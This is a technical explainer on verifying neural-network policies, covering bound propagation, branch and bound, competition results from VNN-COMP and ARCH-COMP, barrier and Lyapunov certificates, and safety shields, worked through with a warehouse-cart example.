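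Nobody can see this at a glance in a network with thousands of units. Interval propagation is a mechanical method that pushes ranges through the network one operation at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1.5 and 0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out that the cart drives. The method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, so it in effect allows for an obstacle that is 1 metre to the left and 1 metre to the right at the same time.

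Splitting the input restores the connection. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most −0.5. The other half gives the same limit, and together the two halves prove the rule. But halving each of a network's d inputs creates 2ᵈ pieces. That is 32 pieces for five sensor readings and about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image.

### Lines instead of ranges

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of h₁ never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and h₂ has a mirror-image line:

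h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

When we add these, x cancels, and y is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is the exact answer, found without any splitting. In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each hidden unit with a line until the limit depends only on the inputs. It can then compute the limit's largest value over X directly. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 never exceeds max(0, x), so it can serve as a lower limit, and the α-CROWN method adjusts these slopes to make the final limit as tight as possible.

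The lines still allow outputs that the units cannot produce. At x = 0 both units output 0, but each line allows 0.5. This gap builds up in a network with many layers, and the limit may again be too loose to prove the rule.

The verifier then uses branch and bound. It picks a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. Within each case the unit is exactly linear, because it either passes on its input or outputs zero. The verifier recomputes the limits, discards the cases in which they prove the rule, and splits the others again. It stops when no cases are left or when it finds an input that breaks the rule. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases, but a single limit can eliminate a huge number of them, and the inputs to many ReLUs never change sign within X.

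*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the annual competition's results for 13 tools, which give an idea of how much splitting contributes. One tool, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that the best tools proved. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 139 by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

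Exact solvers take another route and translate the whole network into constraints. In mixed-integer programming, a ReLU with input z between l (negative) and u (positive) becomes

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

These constraints force h to equal z if a is 1 and to equal 0 if a is 0. If a could also take values in between, the constraints would allow everything up to the straight line used above, so the method is exact only because a must be a whole number. NeuralSAT, another competitor, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records that combination and skips every later case that contains it.

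A verifier is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Exact solvers are complete for ReLU networks, and so is branch and bound if it can split every ReLU. Plain interval or linear bounds are incomplete, but they take little compute. Interval propagation takes only about as much as running the network twice.

### A hard problem with many easy cases

Step-wise verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) shows why. It is built from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "a or b or not c". The benchmark turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer and one input between 0 and 1 per variable. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy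 the formula. The second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. (For example, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends.) An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is therefore a solution of the formula. A verifier that handled every network in polynomial time could thus solve every 3-SAT formula in time polynomial in the formula's size, and no known method does that.

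NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that the networks people train are hard to verify. Even the networks built from 3-SAT formulas weren't all that hard in 2025. Three tools solved all 100 instances, although the formulas had up to 100 variables, which allows about 10³⁰ combinations of values.

NP-hardness also doesn't imply that networks computing the same function are equally hard to verify. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by replacing ReLUs whose input has a fixed sign with ReLUs whose input can be positive or negative. On a benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the instances in 2025. A verifier might therefore prove the rule for only one of two carts that behave identically in every situation.

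The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to support a stronger claim. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, even when the number of clauses is only proportional to the number of variables. The benchmark's encoding needs one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, so the hypothesis implied that exact verification of some networks takes time exponential in their number of hidden units. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the argument for this lower bound no longer holds. Exact verification is still NP-hard, because that result never depended on the hypothesis.

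The refutation doesn't by itself provide a faster verifier, because the encoding only turns formulas into networks. Turning a network into a formula would require describing the arithmetic of every weight bit by bit, and the formula would have far more variables than the network has hidden units. An algorithm that is slightly faster than exponential in the number of variables may still be exponential in the number of hidden units. The competition's solved rates don't depend on the hypothesis, because they are measurements.

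### What the competitions have verified

In VNN-COMP, the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each property. A property counts as solved if the tool proves it or finds a genuine counterexample. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2025 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Label survives changes to between one and all of the pixel values of one image | 18 of 18 |
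| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output stays on one side of a threshold over a whole square | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives small changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value of one image | 125 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice obeys given rules in parts of the state space | 186 of 186 |
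| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Class stays the same throughout a box around one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |

Verifiers solved a larger share of properties on some of the same benchmarks in 2026. On the CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 properties. Over the whole regular track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

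An engineer can't use these percentages to estimate how likely a new network is to pass, because the organisers and benchmark designers chose the problems for their difficulty. For the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, they removed the cases that a simple linear-bound method could prove. For a benchmark introduced in 2026, they chose properties partly because α,β-CROWN had failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds. The best tool solved 63% of that benchmark.

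Verifiers also sometimes give wrong results. One benchmark in 2025 consisted of 50 false properties, with counterexamples hidden where the usual searches would miss them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, but until then users have to rely on the verifier's own code being correct.

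### Why the parameter count misleads

In the table, VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, looks easier to verify than transformers with about 70,000. This is partly because some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, and partly because the 2026 time limits averaged 20 minutes per property for VGGNet16, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers.

The architecture also matters, because a verifier can make a ReLU exactly linear by splitting it into two cases, but it can't do this for attention in a transformer. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then passes the results through a smooth function called softmax. No finite number of cases makes these operations linear, so some slack remains however finely the verifier splits. The transformers in the benchmark are already simplified, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and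 they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

The lattice networks show the opposite effect. They have up to 67 million parameters, but most of those are zeros, left over from rewriting a different design as an ordinary layered network. They also have only two inputs, which makes it practical for the verifier to split the input space. Even a tool that mainly samples inputs reached the right answer for all 32.

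How much can be verified depends on the input set. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers with the same architecture, both trained to be easy to verify. The first was trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, and α,β-CROWN certified a correct label under such changes for 66% of the test images. The second was trained for changes of up to 8/255, and the certified share over that larger range was only 35%. Training for the larger changes also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 84% to 57%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, but α,β-CROWN certified only 60% of the images and ran out of time on 14%, up from 7%.

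Even the larger changes are tiny. A box that lets each pixel value change by up to 1/255 contains only three of the 256 possible values for each, so covering all colour images of 32 by 32 pixels would take more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ boxes. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters for an indoor robot's camera. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 properties in 2025, but a typical property covers a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a cart driving at 1 metre per second covers in 10 microseconds.

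One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the policy. In a benchmark about an aircraft that taxis by camera, one network generates the picture and a second steers. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that account for changes in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 of the benchmark's properties in 2025. Engineers could use the same method to prove a rule for a range of cart positions instead of a range of pixel values. However, the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, so they would also have to establish the accuracy of this additional learned model.

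### How agents compare

Many reinforcement-learning policies are small enough for these tools. If the cart's network takes 20 sensor readings, has two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each and chooses among four actions, it has about 72,000 parameters. That is about the size of the vision transformers, but the network has no attention. Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on ReLU policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They find that bound propagation increasingly outperforms exact solvers as the number of properties grows.

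Image-based policies are harder to verify, mainly because of their inputs. The deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games in 2015 had about 1.7 million parameters, fewer than the CIFAR-100 networks, and took in 28,224 pixel values. Today's verifiers could probably prove that small changes to a particular screen don't alter the network's move. Proving that it obeys a rule such as "never walk towards an enemy" would require a precise description of all the screens that show an enemy nearby, which nobody has.

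Language-model agents are far outside this range. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion, more than 10 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Language models also use attention.

The sentence classifiers in the table are the closest that these benchmarks come to language. Their designers wanted to guarantee, for example, that a chatbot recognises when someone asks whether it is human. A language model first turns the question into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generate paraphrases of the question, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and check whether a small network gives every point in the box the same class. In 2025, the network failed this check for 647 of the 1,080 boxes. Where it passed, the proof covers the small network but not the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall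 outside the box.

### What a single decision leaves out

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one decision or many, and how strong a guarantee they give. Most of the tools above are formal and cover one decision. Methods of this kind are the most mature, but they leave out several things that matter for the cart.

Engineers can't learn from a yes-or-no answer how much of X is dangerous. If the verifier finds one reading for which the cart drives into the obstacle, the policy might fail in a tiny corner of X or in half of it. Some tools therefore compute the whole set of failing inputs. This is even harder, like counting all the solutions of a logic formula instead of finding one. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP found 91% of the failing region in 13 seconds,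 without including any safe inputs. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, found about as much in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Policies with memory pose a different problem. A cart that stores each worker's last detected position chooses its action from both its internal state and the current reading. Checking one decision therefore requires knowing which internal states the cart could be in, and that depends on everything that might have happened before. Existing methods usually over-approximate these states, which can cause false alarms. Transformers that process a long history have the same problem because the whole history is part of their input.

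With several carts, the rules may have to cover combinations of actions. Two carts can each obey "enter only an empty cell" and still collide by entering the same empty cell at the same moment. Marzari and colleagues note that engineers can check the agents separately and in parallel, but leave open when this guarantees the team's safety.

Finally, choosing the right action may not be enough to avoid an accident. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 metres per second when an obstacle appears half a metre ahead. If the cart needs a metre to stop, it will hit the obstacle even though the policy obeys the rule and never chooses to drive forward. The mistake was approaching the corner too fast, before the rule applied.

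## What can be proved about a policy acting over many steps?

A verifier can detect that a cart approaches a corner too fast only if it analyzes the policy and its surroundings together. Closed-loop verification does this by following the loop in which the policy's action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. It therefore needs a model of the dynamics as well as the policy.

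### Following every possible run at once

A simulation follows one run from one starting state. Closed-loop reachability follows all runs together, by tracking a set of states:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Use bound propagation to limit the actions that the policy can choose in that box.
3. Pass the states and actions through the dynamics, and enclose every possible next state in a new box.
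4. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the period of interest.

If no box contains an unsafe state, no run of the model reaches one. If a box does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the box may include states that no run can reach.

These extra states can accumulate quickly. Suppose the cart should follow a line on the floor, and x is its sideways distance from the line in metres. At each step the policy steers back by half the distance, so u = −0.5x and the next position is x + u. The cart starts somewhere between −1 and 1. A verifier that treats x and u as independent ranges gets the following:

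| Step | Positions the cart can reach | Computed enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.13 to 0.13 | −3.4 to 3.4 |
| 4 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −5.1 to 5.1 |

If shelves stand 2 metres to either side, the enclosure reaches them at step 2, although the cart never comes within a metre of them. The enclosure grows because it allows for a cart that is 1 metre to the right and steers further right, which this policy never does.

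Keeping u as a formula in x fixes this. With u = −0.5x, x + u simplifies to 0.5x, and the enclosure is exact. For a neural policy, the formula is only approximate. If linear bounds show that u is always within 0.05 of −0.5x, an enclosure that extends r metres to each side extends 0.5r + 0.05 metres after one step. Over many steps it shrinks towards 0.1 metres to each side, where the steering removes as much slack at each step as the approximation adds. In a system that pushes nearby states apart, every later step magnifies the slack instead.

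The enclosure's shape also adds slack. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around the result has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight such steps, the true set is back where it began, but the enclosure's sides are 16 times as long. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, suspect that this "wrapping error" explains why their tool, which uses upright boxes, is slower than CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, on benchmarks where a vehicle turns. A verifier can also reduce slack by splitting the starting set and following each piece separately, but the computation grows exponentially, as in step-wise verification.

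### What the tools can solve

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural controllers, covering four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. Engineers wrote the dynamics of all 12 as equations. In the table, "width" is the size of the starting range for each variable that isn't fixed, in the benchmark's own units.

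| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Horizon | Starting widths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s, 50 steps | 20 and 1 (positions), 0.2 (speeds) | Verified by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3, with 20 neurons each in two of the three controllers | 5 or 20 s, 10 or 20 steps | 0.02 to 0.1 | All three controllers verified |
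| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | 0.01 to 0.05 | Verified |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice | 5 of 20, in nine networks | 10 s, 10 steps | 4 feet of altitude | 3 cases verified, 5 refuted |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Not given | 1 s, 20 steps | 0.175 and 0.2 | Verified by three tools |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Not given | 0.4 or 1 s, 20 steps | 0.3 | One controller verified, one refuted |
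| Airplane | 12 | Not given | 2 s, 20 steps | 1 in six variables | Refuted |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3 s, 30 steps | 0.01 | Verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | 0.8 in six variables | Verified by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | 36 (positions), 0.56 (speeds) | Unsolved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | 0.2 in two variables | Both controllers verified |
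| Pole on a cart | 4 | Not given | 10 s, 500 steps | 0.1 to 0.2 | Verified only for a smaller starting set |

The benchmarks had 23 cases, counting the different versions of each. At least one tool verified 14 of them, and the tools refuted seven. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

In the cruise-control case, a car follows another at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind, when the car in front suddenly slows down. The rule requires a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that the controller keeps this gap for five seconds, but the proofs don't cover what happens after that. The tools took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to run.

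Refuting a specification is much easier than proving it, because one run that violates it is enough. That is why three tools could refute the specification in the 12-variable airplane case in 2 to 7 seconds. Proving the 12-variable quadrotor case took CORA 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only after shrinking the starting range of each of six variables by a factor of 100, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

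A problem with few variables can still be hard to verify. The docking benchmark has only four, and its dynamics are linear. The rule to be proved caps the spacecraft's speed at a value that depends on its distance from the other craft, and Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear rule for the failures. The starting set also leaves very little slack. At its worst corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second against a limit of 0.403. JuliaReach could prove the rule once the range of starting speeds was halved.

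Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard beginner's exercise in reinforcement learning, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. CORA verified the controller after every starting range was shrunk to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the original volume of starting states. Our warehouse cart's shift takes 1,000 steps, twice as many.

The training method can make a proof much easier. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

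In two of the benchmarks, the result depends on how the system is modeled. In the collision-avoidance case, an aircraft about 130 feet above another is descending at one of four speeds and must stay at least 100 feet away vertically. If the pilot always responds to advice with the middle permitted acceleration, only the two slower descents are safe. If the pilot always picks the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent is safe. In the single-pendulum case, three tools verified the controller and immrax refuted it. Both answers can be correct, because immrax models the network as reacting continuously, while the other tools model it as acting once every 0.05 seconds.

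The 2026 competition used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware as the 2025 one, in which five tools took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The lists of verified, refuted and unsolved cases hardly changed in 2026. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, and on one of the rotating-weight cases from 232 seconds to 66.

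Akinwande and colleagues built CLIPPER, a tool that joins all the steps of a run into one large graph and analyzes it much as α,β-CROWN analyzes a single network. It can split a neuron's input range, the starting set, or the set of states at an intermediate step. With the same budget of 96 pieces, allowing splits at intermediate steps made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set. The team compared six tools on 12 cases from the 2025 competition, four of which turned out to have false specifications. CLIPPER certified six of the eight cases with true specifications, including cruise control in half a second. No tool certified the quadrotor or the docking case.

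CORA had verified the quadrotor in the competition. Akinwande and colleagues solved a different problem because they replaced the continuous equations with a step-by-step approximation, and a proof for the approximation doesn't cover what happens between steps.

All of these specifications concern reaching or avoiding certain states. Other rules depend on the order of events, such as "after picking up a parcel, the cart delivers it before it recharges". To check such a rule, a verifier has to track each run's progress through it. Marzari and colleagues point out that the system combined with this progress record can be exponentially larger than the original.

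### One function instead of many steps

A certificate can prove a property over any number of steps without tracing each one. It consists of a function that assigns a number to each state and a proof that this number changes in a required way over any single step. The property then follows for runs of any length by induction.

For safety, engineers use a barrier function B, which has to meet three conditions:

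- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- If B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next step.

If B starts at or below 0, it can never rise above 0, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for continuous motion, in which the third condition is that B must be falling wherever it equals 0.

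We can check a barrier for the cart by hand. Let v be its speed in metres per second and d its distance in metres from a stationary obstacle. The cart can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/4 metres to stop. Take

B = v²/4 − d

which is positive if the cart can no longer stop in time. Suppose that each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the cart never exceeds 2 metres per second. The policy holds its speed if B is −0.5 or less, and otherwise brakes fully.

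The unsafe states are those with d below 0, where B is positive. The permitted starting states are those with B at most 0. The third condition has two cases. If the cart holds its speed, it covers at most 0.2 metres, so B rises from −0.5 or less to at most −0.3. If it brakes, its speed falls by 0.2 and it covers 0.1v − 0.01 metres. Its new stopping distance is (v − 0.2)²/4 = v²/4 − 0.1v + 0.01, which is shorter by the distance covered, so B doesn't change. B also stays the same if the cart comes to a halt partway through the step. The cart therefore never hits the obstacle, however many steps the shift lasts.

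The cart at the blind corner was moving at 2 metres per second when an obstacle appeared half a metre ahead. In that state, B is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the certificate doesn't cover it. To cover blind corners, the engineers would have to measure d to the nearest place where an obstacle could be hidden, which would make the cart slow down as it approached them.

A Lyapunov function can prove that a system is stable, meaning that it settles at a goal state. The function V is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere. In the region where V is below some limit c, V decreases at every step from any state except the goal. Since V only falls, a run that starts in the region can't leave it, and under mild conditions it converges to the goal. For the cart that follows a line, V = x² works. The next position is 0.5x, so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

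If the dynamics are random, no useful function may fall every time, but one can fall on average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale. To prove that a system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 95%, a reach-avoid supermartingale V has to meet these conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
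- V is at least 20 in every unsafe state.
- Until the run reaches the goal or V reaches 20, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Requiring the quantity to fall by a fixed amount on average at each step also rules out the system wandering forever.

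Suppose the cart is 3 cells from the edge of the loading dock and is driving away from it, towards a goal 10 cells from the edge. Each step moves it one cell further away with probability 80% and one cell back with probability 20%. At a distance of k cells, let V = 3^(3−k), which is 1 at the start and 27 at the edge. The expected next value is 0.8 × V/3 + 0.2 × 3V, or about 0.87V, so V falls on average at every step. The chance of going over the edge is therefore at most 1/27, or 3.7%. The actual chance is about 1.6%.

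### Finding a certificate

A suitable function for a quadrotor is too hard to guess, so researchers train a neural network to be the certificate, often together with the controller. Usually, a learner fits the network to the conditions on a sample of states, and a verifier then looks for any state, sampled or not, that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its sample and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain. It may never end, but this doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because a different network might have worked.

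Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the two halves of the loop, training and verification. Their loss uses bounds on how badly the network breaks the conditions over whole sets of states, whereas an ordinary loss measures this only at individual states. For example, for the first condition it penalises the lowest value that B could take anywhere in the unsafe set. A total loss of zero proves that all three conditions hold everywhere. The third condition is the hardest because it concerns the states where B is 0, and these move whenever the network changes. The method finds them again in each round by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding the pieces where B can't be 0.

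Checking a certificate is itself a step-wise verification problem. Engineers combine the policy, the dynamics and the certificate into one network and check whether any input violates the certificate's conditions. Marzari and colleagues therefore say that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The input set is also far larger than in most step-wise problems, because a certificate has to hold throughout the region where the system operates.

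This keeps the certified systems small. Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 report describes cersyve, a benchmark in the neural network competition with nine control tasks. The tasks have two to six state variables, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. For each task, the verifier must show that every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the constraints, and that the system never leaves the set of such states.

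In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) studied a larger example, a quadrotor model with ten state variables. They trained a controller and a certificate of contraction, which guarantees that any two runs in a region draw closer together. Training and verification took less than ten minutes. The method checks 2ⁿ corners of a set of matrices for n state variables, or 1,024 corners for this quadrotor.

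Guarantees are harder to prove for systems with random dynamics. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents certificates for such systems with up to five variables, whereas an earlier method found none for systems with three or more. The paper also trains controllers together with their certificates, for a 95% chance of reaching the goal safely.

The warehouse cart needs four variables for its own position, heading and speed, plus four for each worker's position and velocity. With three workers, the total is 16, which is more than in any of these certified examples, even without camera images to interpret.

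Some systems have a structure that avoids this growth. In a monotone system, raising any state variable now never lowers any variable later. Queues of cars can behave like this, since extra cars now rarely mean fewer cars later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) shows that barrier certificates for such systems can be monotone too, so checking a finite number of places along the boundary is enough. The method learns from data and doesn't need equations for the dynamics, but the system must be monotone. The cart isn't monotone, because turning further left can take it to either side of a shelf, depending on where it was heading.

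### A proof about an imitation

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor's state has six variables, and the network has only 275 parameters. The task is to prove that a Lyapunov function V decreases. Ladner and colleagues list 80 instances in the 2026 competition, each covering a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two values.

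The benchmark used in these proofs replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so that the whole problem contains only ReLUs and no sines or cosines. A completed proof therefore shows that the controller stabilises this approximation of the quadrotor. It applies to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

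Suppose V falls by at least m at each step in the model, the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most e, and V changes by at most K per unit of distance. Then V falls by at least m − K·e in reality, so the proof carries over wherever K·e is less than m. This condition always fails near the goal, because m shrinks to zero there. For the cart that follows a line, take V = |x|, which halves at each step in the model. If the real position can differ from the prediction by 1 centimetre, the next distance is at most 0.5|x| + 0.01 metres. This bound is less than |x| only if the cart is more than 2 centimetres from the line. The engineers can therefore promise that the cart gets to within about 2 centimetres of the line, but not that it gets any closer.

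Verifiers can build such an error into the proof by treating it as a disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues define their systems with a set of possible perturbations, any of which can occur at each step, and the enclosures allow for all of them. The unicycle benchmark, for example, includes an error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. For certificates, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains Lyapunov functions that still decrease under any disturbance smaller than a given limit, which can vary with the state. It demonstrates this on six systems, but warns that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables. The proof would work equally well for a gust of wind or a world model's error, and the limit could be looser in regions where the model is less accurate.

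But the limit has to be established for every state in the region, which the average losses of a deep world model can't guarantee. For LSNC-ReLU itself this is manageable, because the equations of motion are known. A verifier could compare the network with them throughout the region, or certify the equations directly, as earlier work did.

When a model is learned from measurements, the engineers have no equations to compare it with. They could measure its error on a grid of states and assume that the error changes only slowly between neighbouring points. With 100 values for each of six variables, the grid has a trillion points. At 100 measurements per second, a real quadrotor would need over 300 years to visit them all, even if it could jump instantly from one to the next.

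Equations written by engineers also differ from the systems they describe. The airplane benchmark sets the mass, the gravitational acceleration and the three main moments of inertia to 1, so neither a proof nor a refutation would apply to any particular aircraft.

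## Can a small verified component make an unverified agent safe?

Closed-loop verification has so far handled only small controllers, partly because the verifier has to follow everything the policy might do. A guard removes that burden by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing any that isn't known to be safe. Engineers then have to prove that every action the guard lets through keeps the system safe, and that the guard always has a safe action available. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for a network of any size, even while the network is still learning.

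A guard can also be much simpler than the policy, because it has less to decide. The cart's policy has to account for routes, parcels and battery charge, while a guard that keeps the cart from driving off the loading dock needs only the distance to the edge and the cart's speed.

### A shield worked out by hand

Researchers call such a guard a shield. Suppose a row of five floor cells leads to the edge of the dock. The cart's state is the number of free cells ahead of it (0 to 4) and its speed (0 to 3 cells per step). At each step the policy lowers the speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one, within those limits. The cart then moves forward at the new speed, and falls if that speed is greater than the number of free cells ahead.

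In some states the cart is still on the floor but can no longer be saved. The following procedure finds them:

1. Mark every state in which all the available choices take the cart over the edge.
2. Mark every state in which each choice leads either over the edge or into a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

| Speed | 0 cells ahead | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
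| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | doomed (step 1) | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | doomed (step 1) | doomed (step 1) | doomed (step 2) | safe | safe |

Each of the 16 safe states has at least one action that leads to another safe state, and the shield permits only those actions. At speed 1 with two cells ahead, the cart may slow down or hold its speed. Speeding up would put it on the last cell at speed 2, where it would be certain to fall at the next step. A guard that checked only one step ahead would allow this, because the cart would still be on the floor. If the cart starts in a safe state, the shield keeps it in one however long the shift lasts. When the dynamics are random, the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is a safe state.

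Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use an equation that expresses the same computation:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}

Here f(s, a) is the next state, and ℓ is negative in states where the failure has already happened. In the example, let ℓ be 1 on the floor and −1 over the edge. If we start from V = ℓ and apply the equation repeatedly, V becomes −1 in exactly the doomed states.

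Alshiekh and colleagues applied shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018. According to *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, they built the shield from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. A table like the one above is practical only if the guard tracks few variables. For larger systems, engineers can use a formula instead, such as a barrier function.

### Guards that check their own model

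The shield's protection depends on the accuracy of its model of the cart's motion. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) combine a guard with a check on the model. They first prove a hybrid program safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The program usually permits several actions in each state, and the agent learns which works best. The ModelPlex method supplies two monitors. One tests whether the last step matched the program's equations, and the other lists the actions that the proof permits in the current state.

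In this scheme, called Justified Speculative Control, the agent can try any of the permitted actions as long as the last step matched the model. If it didn't match, the agent may take any action. The restrictions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so there is no longer a proof that obeying them is safe. The agent has no proved fallback then, although one variant rewards it for moving back towards states that the model describes. The safety theorem therefore covers only environments that match the model.

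Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple cruise-control task, in which a car must follow another without hitting or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of them, and the guarded learner from none. But the guarded car lost the leader from 12,375 starts and followed it properly from only 473. The model always allows the car to increase the gap, so a policy can be safe without doing the task. When the researchers randomly disturbed the cars' positions on 5% of steps, which the model didn't account for, the guarded policy crashed from five starts.

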